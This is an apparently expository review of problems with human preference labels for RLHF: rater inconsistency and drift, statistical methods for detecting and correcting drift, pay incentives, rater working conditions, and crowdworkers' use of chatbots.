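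Even 11 per cent would matter to a developer deciding which requests a model should refuse. But the new verdicts may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether filtering or weighting labels in this way improves a reward model. They also found no simple way to screen for inconsistency, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it.

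### Inattention, noise and real disagreement

A simpler explanation for the contradictions is that people weren't paying attention. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared pairs of videos, and the researchers kept only the answers participants felt confident about. In the researchers' experience, low confidence on platforms such as Prolific often means someone has rushed or lost interest, and less often that they are truly unsure.

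Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them. But someone who passes an attention check can still lose interest ten minutes later when rating a greeting. Raters with no preference also have good reason to stop paying attention, so lack of preference and inattention will often explain the same label.

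Another objection is that a better reward model could handle the inconsistency by estimating how noisy each rater and item is, and learning that scores for greetings carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as when someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts. But they argue that a single noise term cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to irrelevant wording.

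The objection seems largely right for labels that reflect no preference, since a model can give noisy items less weight without knowing why they are noisy. It is weaker for systematic effects. A model can correct for length only if someone includes length as a factor and decides how much of raters' preference for longer answers is legitimate. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not determine how much is legitimate.

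Li and colleagues offer a third interpretation, that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. Raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while more educated raters gave lower ones. Traits like these explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, compared with 27 per cent for features of the requests. Even so, models predicted harm scores significantly better when they took account of the individual rater.

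Differences between people cannot explain why one person contradicts themselves, the problem Ghafouri and colleagues set out to study. A wide spread of scores also doesn't necessarily mean that people have different values. In PRISM, eight people gave the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100, probably because they used the slider differently. The evidence of real disagreement would be stronger if each person gave the same answer again later and answered related questions consistently.

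### When raters mean different things by "helpful"

A rater who passes every consistency test may still interpret a question differently from how the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

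Suppose a student tells a chatbot that their dog has just died and they can't concentrate on revising for an exam. Answer A lists five study techniques. Answer B offers sympathy and suggests asking for an extension. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose A, and will choose it again if the comparison is repeated a week later with the answers swapped or the prompt reworded. These checks compare the rater only with themselves, so they can't show whether the rater has a stable preference or keeps misreading "helpful" in the same way.

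Averaging labels doesn't solve the problem of raters interpreting "helpful" differently. If 70 per cent of raters take it to mean informative, the reward model will mostly learn to reward information, even if all of them would have chosen the more supportive response had the instructions mentioned emotional support. The result would then depend on how many raters of each kind the vendor happened to recruit.

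Researchers can look for types of item on which otherwise similar raters diverge, a pattern psychologists call differential item functioning. For example, two groups might choose the more detailed answer equally often on programming questions, but when the user is upset, one group might choose it 75 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Overall agreement could hide this gap if most of the prompts were about programming.

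Such a gap could mean that the groups understand the word differently or that they have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question in the first case and considering personalised models in the second. To find out which applies, a project could interview raters. It could also define "helpful" more precisely and show both groups new comparisons of the same type. If the gap closes, at least some of it probably came from the wording. But raters may be following a definition they disagree with, so it would help to ask them separately which answer they would want for themselves.

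## Drift over time: detection and correction

Exam boards also face rater drift, a gradual change in raters' criteria while the task stays the same. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) describe it as a change in how essay markers interpret and use established scoring criteria.

Suppose a team of raters chose the more detailed of two answers in 60 per cent of comparisons in March and 68 per cent in June. The raters may have come to value detail more, which would be drift. Alternatively, the June policy may write better detailed answers, the researchers may have added a line about completeness to the guidelines in April, or the vendor may have replaced half the team in May. Three records help to distinguish these explanations: anchor comparisons, whose answers never change; the guideline version used for each label; and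 the month each rater joined.

| What changed | Anchor comparisons | Labels sorted by guideline version | Labels sorted by when the rater joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' criteria (drift) | Rate moves, usually gradually | Rate moves within one version | Rate moves among raters who stayed |
| The policy's outputs | Rate stays put while ordinary comparisons change | No jump at a new version | Every group changes on new outputs only |
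| The guidelines | Rate jumps | Jump on the date of the new version | Every group jumps at about the same time |
| The workforce | Overall rate moves | No jump at a new version | Each group is steady, but the groups differ |

Turnover alone can look like substantial drift in a small team. If individual raters' rates on the same comparisons have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for ten raters has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Replacing all ten could easily move the average by four or five points, even if no individual rater's judgments had changed.

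Guidelines can also change informally. In OpenAI's 2020 project, a researcher's answer in the shared chat room could have changed many people's labels by the next morning. Projects should therefore date such answers as well as the official versions of the guidelines.

### What OpenAI found in 2019 and 2020

A changing policy can make raters' standards drift, and it can also change the labels in ways that only look like drift. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues first had raters score outputs from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing mix of outputs. A summary that earned a 7 among the first policy's outputs might earn only a 5 once most summaries were better. A reward model trained on both scores would learn from two different scales.

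Comparisons remove this particular problem. A rater who has become two points stricter with every answer still prefers the same one.

They don't protect against a change in what raters care about. Suppose summary A of the wedding post is two points better than summary B on coverage and one point worse on accuracy. A rater who gives accuracy 1.5 times the weight of coverage will choose A, since a gain of 2 outweighs a loss of 1.5. If that weight gradually rises to 2.5, the same rater will choose B.

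Labels for single answers, such as "harmful", can also drift as the mix of answers changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Levari and colleagues on how a category's share of a sample can affect how readily people apply it. As a policy learns to avoid harmful answers, raters who see fewer of them might start to flag milder ones.

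In 2019, OpenAI collected labels while the model was still training, and often found bad ones too late. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, so a poor rater's labels could be used to train the reward model before the quality checks identified that rater.

Deleting the bad labels would have repaired the next reward model, because each retraining started from scratch on all the labels collected so far, but the policy had already trained against the old reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. This leaves time for checks, but the outputs change with every batch, so projects that work this way need anchor comparisons to distinguish the effects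 of a new policy from a change in the raters.

In 2020, OpenAI collected comparisons in batches and checked for what its researchers called "labeler drift". Most batches included comparisons between a human-written reference summary and one from the supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate such references. A change in how often raters preferred the reference would suggest that their criteria had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

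The check probably required little extra labeling, since comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a reference were also useful for training. They made up about a third of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind the final reward models.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because OpenAI replaced the supervised baseline several times. The training data for the second reward model included 12,779 comparisons between one baseline and the references. Later rounds added no more of these, and they added only 438 and 1,335 comparisons between the references and that baseline's two successors of the same size. A new baseline may be better or worse than the old one, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. Unless OpenAI kept using the old pairs outside the training data, it had no single fixed anchor for the whole project.

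These pairs were also a poor test for some kinds of drift. The baselines were trained on the references and probably wrote summaries of similar length, so the rate would hardly have changed if raters had increasingly preferred longer summaries. That drift would have mattered when raters judged OpenAI's RLHF-trained models, which wrote longer summaries than the references. Using several kinds of anchor would detect more kinds of drift. For example, some pairs could offer a choice between a longer answer and a more accurate one, or between a more cautious answer and a more helpful one.

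Developers have published very little about drift in the preference data behind current commercial models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers annotator drift in one row of a table of common errors, which lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies.

Outsiders can't easily study rater drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually omit what each rater had seen before and how long they had been working. Without rater identities, an outsider can't distinguish drift from turnover. Agreement statistics won't reveal a shift that all the raters share.

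### Rescoring old exam papers

Exam boards need to know whether an essay that earned a 4 last time would still earn a 4 now. They usually check this with trend scoring, in which the new markers rescore a selection of old papers.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a school testing programme, compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement between two markers in the earlier year. NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, wants the two figures to be within 8 per cent of each other for items worth two or three points, and within 10 per cent for items worth four to six. The programme has no cross-year figures for arts in 2008, because the scoring procedures had changed, or for writing in 2011, when the test moved to computers. A preference project should likewise start a new series after a major revision of its guidelines.

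A match rate alone can miss a shift in one direction. Say two markers used to agree on 80 per cent of papers, with the second marker higher on 10 per cent and lower on 10 per cent. If new markers match the old scores on 75 per cent, but are higher on 5 per cent and lower on 20 per cent, the match rate is still within 8 points of the old rate even though marking has become stricter.

The apparent direction of drift can depend on how the board selects the old papers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the only scores are 1 and 2, and a rescored paper is equally likely to get either, whatever it got before. If the board picks 50 papers with each score, the average stays at 1.5. If it picks 90 papers that scored 2 and 10 that scored 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers appear stricter. If it picks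 20 that scored 2 and 80 that scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the same markers appear more lenient.

One method for detecting drift groups papers by the score the first marker gave them. Within each group, the board compares the second scores the papers received at the time with the scores they receive now, then combines the results across groups. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 papers, this method detected drift well, while the usual analysis did not work.

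A preference project can easily mistake ordinary rater inconsistency for drift. Suppose it takes 200 comparisons in which raters chose the longer answer in March and relabels them in June. If careful raters reverse 15 per cent of such labels even within a few days, only about 85 per cent of the June labels will favour the longer answer, which looks like a shift away from preferring longer answers. The right baseline is a set of similar comparisons that raters labelled twice in March. If 85 per cent of the second labels also favoured the longer answer, there is no sign of drift.

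Drift in testing seems to have only a small effect on students' scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in 2019, in which essay markers became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient over time, depending on the trait. The estimated cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

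But Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest in stable scores. Shifts in opposite directions may also have partly cancelled each other out. Exam markers work to established criteria, often with benchmark papers, so people who choose between two chatbot answers may well drift more.

### Modelling each marker's severity

The many-facet Rasch model, introduced in 1989, separates the quality of a paper from the severity of whoever marked it. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, builds on a version in which severity can change over time. The odds that a paper gets score $k$ instead of $k-1$ are

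$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \exp\left[1.7\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_k)\right]$$

where $\theta_j$ is the ability of student $j$, $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of marker $r$ in period $t$, and $d_k$ is the difficulty of getting from score $k-1$ to $k$. If a marker's severity rises by 0.3, the odds of the higher score are multiplied by $e^{-0.51}$, or about 0.60. A paper that had an even chance of the higher score now has a chance of 37.5 per cent.

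Earlier versions estimated each period's severity independently, which wastes information because a marker who is strict on Monday is usually strict on Tuesday. Uto assumes instead that severity stays near its previous value:

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ measures how much marker $r$ drifts, and is close to zero for a stable marker. In simulations, this assumption reduced the average error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28 with two markers per paper, and from 0.24 to 0.17 when every marker scored every paper. However, Uto's model had an advantage because the simulated scores were generated from it.

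Uto also designed a test with real people and known drift. Ten people marked 134 student essays over four days. Five others followed instructions to change how they marked, such as becoming stricter every day, more lenient every day, or alternating between the two. A preference project could test its drift monitoring the same way, by asking two or three trusted raters to drift on purpose and keeping their labels out of the training data.

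*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds that a score may depend on the papers a marker has just read. Likewise, a rater who has just seen several terrible answers may be generous to a mediocre one.

Preference projects can't copy these models directly, because severity cancels out in comparisons. They could instead track a particular taste, such as a taste for length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r_A - r_B + \gamma_{rt}(\ell_A - \ell_B)\right)$$

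Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of an answer's length, and $\gamma_{rt}$ is the extra weight that rater $r$ gives to length in week $t$. To estimate $\gamma_{rt}$, a project needs several raters to judge the same comparisons, or the same comparisons to recur over time. In OpenAI's 2020 project, most comparisons were each judged by only one rater.

### How many anchor comparisons it takes

At the start of a hypothetical project, raters prefer the reference in 60 per cent of anchor comparisons. The project collects 200 anchor labels a week, so the standard error of a weekly rate is

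$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. A week at 65 per cent is therefore unremarkable. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point shift, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the project needs about 750 labels, or nearly four weeks' worth. This assumes that the original 60 per cent is exact. If the project has to estimate that figure too, it needs about 1,500 labels from each period.

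Using the same pairs every week reduces these numbers, because the mix of pairs no longer varies. If 90 per cent of raters prefer the reference in half of the pairs and 30 per cent do in the other half, the average is still 60 per cent. But the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.7 points, and about 470 labels are enough to detect the 5-point shift. However, raters may remember the pairs, as they can with gold-standard items.

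These numbers apply to a whole workforce. If 20 raters share the work, each provides only ten anchor labels a week, and detecting a 5-point shift in one rater would take about 75 weeks. Detecting a 20-point shift would take about four weeks, so anchors can reveal large changes in individual raters but not small ones.

### Pooling weeks with a CUSUM chart

A manager who investigates whenever the weekly figure is more than two standard errors from 60 per cent will have a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. If the figure shifts by 5 points, the manager will miss the shift in about seven weeks out of ten.

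A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, adds up small deviations from week to week. To detect a rise from 60 to 65 per cent, the manager calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 62.5)$$

where $x_t$ is the week's rate in per cent and the sum starts at zero. The value 62.5 is halfway between the normal rate and the shifted one, so the sum tends to return to zero in normal weeks and to grow after a shift. The manager investigates once it passes 10. A second sum, which adds $57.5 - x_t$ each week, detects falls.

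| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who preferred the reference | 62% | 59% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 |

No weekly figure in the table is two standard errors above 60 per cent, but the sum passes 10 in week 6. The sum was last at zero in week 2, so the shift probably began around week 3, and the manager can start by looking at labels from that week onward.

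With these settings, false alarms would occur about once every three years, and the chart would take a little under five weeks on average to detect a 5-point shift. A rule based on each week's result alone, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 11 weeks. The chart can't identify the cause of a shift, so the manager has to check the dates of guideline changes and new hires. The manager should also restart the chart whenever the anchor pairs change.

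### Recent studies of labels over time

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their runs of identical labels grew longer over time, and their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The cumulative figure was still 0.76 at the end, so it did not show how low agreement was in the last batches. Staff who score the US national science assessment also have cumulative agreement reports, and according to NCES they periodically print a copy to compare with earlier ones.

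Agreement was also higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. It was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. They recommend that everyone complete a batch within a set period.

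That advice is easy to follow and may well help, but the study can't isolate the effect of timing. The students relabelled each tweet after less than a day on average in the first two batches and after more than 20 days in the last, so the time gap grew along with any fatigue or boredom. The later batches also coincided with tests and the end of the semester.

Three people who label the same tweet within the same minute are probably working in the same sitting. They couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have talked, and 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task where the line between "negative" and "neutral" is often unclear. Since nobody relabelled the early tweets, the study also can't show whether any one student's criteria changed.

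Zamaraeva and colleagues tested for drift with hidden repeats. Two researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Each of two batches repeated 40 early items later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67, and few of the changes were to or from "annoying".

This rules out only strong drift. If 19 of 80 labels change, chance is an unlikely explanation only when at least 15 of the changes go in the same direction. The repeats also came from within a batch, so they couldn't reveal drift between batches, and one researcher did find more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first.

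The other rater reported growing more sensitive to the phrase, and labelled 11.5 per cent of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the main set but 17.9 per cent in a later set. The later set contained different uses, which may explain some of the increase. Random order partly protected the comparison between 2019 and 2026 papers, because drift within a batch would have affected both years about equally.

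In a study by Shvets, an expert labelled each of a set of Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Chance-corrected agreement between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where each segment began, but 0.17 to 0.29 for the segment's label. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the disagreement. However, the expert did not repeat the task after only a few days, so we can't tell how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency rather than drift.

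*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes raters without stable preferences, who can change their labels without changing their criteria. To distinguish this from drift, preference projects need to compare how often raters repeat their choices after short and long intervals. If a rater repeats 80 per cent of their choices after three days and the same share after three months, there is little sign of drift. A fall to 65 per cent after three months, with most of the changes in the same direction, would be much stronger evidence of it.

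Drift can also happen within an hour or so. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. One worker improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered, yet passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers selected this worker and two others because their accuracy changed in distinctive ways, so the examples don't show how common such drift is. With thousands of workers, a few such patterns could arise by chance.

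### Correcting drift

Before correcting any labels, the project team has to decide which ones are wrong. Raters may have improved with practice, in which case the early labels need correcting. Experts can help by judging comparisons on which early and late labels differ, without knowing which label came first. The experts' criteria may have drifted too, so they should also consult the written reasons for decisions made at the start of the project.

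Recalibration is the mildest correction. Raters return to examples from their original training and discuss where they would now choose differently. A two-hour session for 40 raters takes 80 hours of rater time, enough for 1,200 comparisons at four minutes each. Recalibration improves only future labels, and it can undo changes that had improved the raters' judgment.

New examples help when the old ones no longer resemble the policy's outputs. A guideline for choosing between two clumsy answers is little use when raters are comparing two fluent answers, one of which contains a subtle mistake. Experts have to find and explain the new cases, and their choices can unintentionally change the standard. Including some of the original examples makes such a change easier to notice.

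Relabelling corrects work that raters have already done. In exam marking, Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends rescoring the papers most likely to have wrong scores, including those scored by markers who do badly on benchmark papers. This works well when a few raters have drifted, but it is expensive when the whole workforce has.

If a project collects 4,000 labels a week and the CUSUM chart indicates four bad weeks, relabelling everything from those weeks means paying for another 16,000 labels. A 5-point shift would produce a net change of only about 800. If careful raters normally reverse 15 per cent of their choices when they repeat the same comparisons, about 2,400 labels would change even without drift. It is better to relabel a random few hundred first, find out which kinds of comparison have shifted, and concentrate on those.

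Statistical adjustment can correct for drift without discarding labels. For example, a project could train its reward model with a term for the raters' changing taste for length, then remove that term when scoring answers. This takes little compute, but someone has to identify what changed, and the estimate depends on having enough anchors or shared comparisons. If the policy's longer answers did improve, a badly identified model may treat the improvement as drift and remove it.

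Testing programmes have used adjustments of this general kind. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, describe adjustments for raters in statewide results and warn that changes in marking can make essay questions unsuitable as anchors between one year's test and the next. Such changes spoil the comparison between students that testers use anchors to make, whereas preference projects use anchors to detect the changes themselves.

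Retiring old labels takes the least work but loses the most data. It makes most sense when tastes have changed for good reason. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that raters in public preference datasets tended to favour answers that used "rather than", while their own two researchers found about one in ten uses in 2026 papers annoying. A phrase that seems careful in one answer may grate once every chatbot uses it, and training on the older labels would still reward it.

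Age alone is a poor reason to retire a label. Early labels often cover obvious mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. Without those labels, the reward model may fail to penalise such a mistake if the policy starts making it again.

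## Pay, time limits and cheating

A rater who earns $1 per comparison makes $15 an hour by spending four minutes on each one, and $60 an hour by spending one minute. Pay per item therefore rewards speed, and only quality checks discourage skimming. Hourly pay removes that reward, but slow work then costs the company money, so many vendors limit the time for each task. If they pay only for the allotted time, hourly pay is in effect pay per item. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a worker for the vendor Telus who might need ten minutes to review a video with a five-minute allowance, and would be paid for five.

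| Scheme | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Taking enough time | Slow work, or time limits that bring back the rush |
| Pay per item | Speed | A guess earns as much as a careful choice |
| Bonus for passing checks | Enough care to pass | Little reason to do better than that |
| Bonus for the top-ranked raters | Outdoing colleagues | Less reason to help each other with hard cases |
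| Pay that rises with measured quality | More care at every level | Raters aim at whatever the company measures |
| Removal after failed checks | Avoiding failure | Safe, conventional choices, or a new account |

Many projects combine base pay with a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, and 47 of the 88 that described their incentives used both.

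Pay thresholds can create odd incentives. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that collects exam questions in many languages, pays 50 cents a question for contributions of up to 500 questions and 60 cents a question for contributions of 501 to 800. The higher rate applies to the whole contribution, so before extras a contributor earns $250 for 500 questions and $300.60 for 501. Past 2,000 questions, the contributor earns a flat $50 for another thousand, or 5 cents a question.

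*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) ranked people who did office tasks and paid the top quarter of those whose work was valid 1.5 times the daily rate. Two people did each task, and the faster one could score more points if both had got it right without revision. Rewarding speed makes sense when someone can check the finished work, such as a spreadsheet. With preference labels, a guess often looks like a careful choice, so rewarding speed would mostly reward guessing.

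### Paying for care that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal–agent problem: one party pays for effort it can't observe. Liu and colleagues analysed it for preference labels in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The company sees only how a rater did on $n$ checked items. The rater knows the pay rule and chooses how much care to take, which is the commitment rate $\theta$ from the earlier models. On average, the rater tries to maximise

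$$G(w) - E(\theta)$$

where $w$ is the pay, $G(w)$ is what the money is worth to the rater, and $E(\theta)$ is the cost of the effort. $G$ flattens out as pay rises, so the rater is risk-averse and prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100. The company gets the value of the labels minus $w$. Ideally it would see $\theta$ directly, name the level it wanted, and pay a fixed sum that just made the job worth taking. Any real pay rule falls short of this.

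Suppose raters earn a $100 bonus for repeating their earlier choice on at least 86 of 100 repeated items, and reverse one label in 20 even when they are careful. A rater with a commitment rate of 0.80, who takes care on 80 per cent of items and guesses on the rest, has an expected score of exactly 86 and a 57 per cent chance of the bonus. The chance rises to 95 per cent at a rate of 0.90, but only to 99 per cent at 0.95. If each extra percentage point of care near this level takes effort the rater values at $1.50, the rater's best choice is about 0.91, ignoring risk aversion.

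More checking makes the rater less careful if the pass mark stays the same. With 1,000 repeats and a pass mark of 860, luck matters less, so the rater can stay closer to the pass mark, and the best level of effort falls to about 0.85. With 10,000 repeats, it falls to 0.82. Liu and colleagues proved in their paper on golden questions that, for a wide range of tests with a fixed pass mark, effort converges to the boundary as $n$ grows.

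The company can raise the pass mark until it gets the care it wants. But the rater will still aim close enough to the mark to miss the bonus sometimes through bad luck, and a risk-averse rater needs extra pay to accept that risk. This extra pay makes up most of the shortfall from the ideal, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$.

When pay rises steadily with the score, a little bad luck lowers pay only slightly, and extra care raises it whatever level the rater starts from. The shortfall then shrinks like $1/n$, and Liu and colleagues proved that no pay rule can improve on that rate. Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 divides the shortfall by 100 with this kind of pay, but only by about 14 with a pass-or-fail bonus. These rates leave out constants, so they can't be used to determine which scheme is better for a project with 50 checks per rater.

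Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that bonuses work extremely well, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. They assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. A worker who can only work hard or not at all can't ease off to just above the threshold for the bonus. Raters can reduce their effort by small amounts, such as by being careful on 85 per cent of items instead of 91, so the newer assumption seems more realistic.

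The type of check matters as well as the number. If the expected score is $(1+c\theta)/2$, each checked item carries information about $\theta$ equal to

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\theta^2}$$

At $\theta = 0.9$, this is 2.36 for repeated items with $c = 0.9$ and 0.18 for expert review with $c = 0.4$. For the same number of checks, expert review would leave a shortfall about 13 times as large as repeated items would with steadily rising pay, and 3.6 times as large with a bonus. Repeated items lose this advantage if careful raters contradict themselves as often as the small three-day retest suggested.

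### How realistic the assumptions are

Risk aversion is the easiest assumption to defend. If raters cared only about their average pay, the company could reach the ideal by checking a single item. With the numbers above, it would have to make about $333 depend on whether a rater's two labels for one comparison matched. Few people would accept that, least of all the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, whose median wage was $15 an hour and 86 per cent of whom worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

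To set the right pass mark and bonus, the company also has to know how much effort careful work takes each rater. A vendor with thousands of raters and new tasks every month can't know this. If it sets the pass mark too high, some raters will give up. At a commitment rate of 0.60, a rater in the example has a 2 per cent chance of the bonus, so trying slightly harder earns almost nothing. Such mistakes do less harm when pay rises steadily with the score.

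The model's weakest assumption is that careless raters guess. If pay depends on answering repeated items consistently, a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn more than a careful rater who changes their mind on one item in 20. If pay depends on agreement with an expert, raters earn more by predicting the expert's taste than by reporting their own. The model also fixes the number of labels, so it can't show whether hourly pay or pay per item is better.

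These results rest mostly on mathematics and simulation. The 90-person experiment on Prolific did not vary pay. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' face-labelling study, bonuses alone did not raise quality.

Raters can respond to a pay rule only if they know it. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, just 14 per cent of workers said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear.

### What raters say about the rules

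The organisers advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025. It drew responses from 160 data workers in the United States, including search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots, and 15 of them also gave interviews. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond, and the union organises workers in this industry, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all raters, but they do show which problems come up repeatedly.

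| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Metrics somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| No pay for time spent on qualification tests | 53% |
| Tasks they lacked the training for, several times a week or more | 46% |
| Suspended at some point | 31% |
| No pay for training time | 26% |

Sixty-nine per cent had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,250 words takes the full five minutes. On some Outlier projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it.

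Time limits may also affect which raters label which items. A third of respondents said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on because the time limit was too short. If careful readers skip the long items, those items go to people willing to rush them. A project could test this by randomly giving some raters more time and comparing their accuracy on hard gold-standard items.

Some workers complain about how disagreement is treated. The former Outlier worker said managers called subjective projects objective, and recalled a reviewer without relevant expertise marking down an expert's work. A rater at the vendor GlobalLogic said the company expected 97 per cent accuracy, with guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw. If that target applied to preferences, it was well above the 73 per cent rate at which OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other in 2020.

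Of the workers who had been suspended, 88 per cent received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of community guidelines, got what looked like a template reply from support, and returned only after a manager intervened. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said platforms claim they give few reasons so that scammers won't learn the rules. That concern is fair when the reason would reveal a gold-standard item, but a vendor can tell a rater "you are missing factual errors in medical answers" without revealing which item exposed the problem.

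More recent reporting describes similar conditions in better-paid work. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for overruns. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, and Victoria's paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over the final two weeks. A second worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a team of 30 for Yandex before learning by email that the project was over. Bianet also reported that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it had misclassified contractors and not paid them for time in queues, though a settlement doesn't establish whether such claims were true.

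None of this evidence measures the labels themselves, but it suggests that companies sometimes cause what they later record as carelessness. In those cases, removing the rater would not fix the cause.

### Random clicking, shared accounts and chatbots

Raters themselves can also be to blame for careless or dishonest work, which is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the labels of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. All 41 had already been paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples.

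Shared accounts are harder to prove. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, and none of the 50 on Prolific did. This may mean that some people ran several accounts or worked together, but unrelated people can also share a network.

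The newest and most direct evidence on AI use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, in which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

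These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably pushes the estimate up. Three quarters also used other AI services, which the histories didn't cover, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Most of their work was research studies, and they used AI more often in longer ones. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day may be more tempted to use AI than someone who fills in a short questionnaire.

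People seem to under-report using AI on studies. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever done so. A method that hid individual answers gave 14 per cent. But 63 per cent used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 per cent of these weekly users had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the true share would be at least 43 per cent. Some people may have forgotten, or may not have counted asking AI about a single question.

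Other measurements vary widely between platforms. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Xu and Malkin looked for copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. They suspected AI use by 8 per cent of people on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the percentages are rough, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

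Raters may also use AI because a manager told them to. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said raters on Google's models were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long.

### Why a choice is harder to check than text

A rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on a phone and click the answer it recommends. The label will look like any other because it is a single click, without the style, formatting or pasted text that can reveal chatbot use in a written answer.

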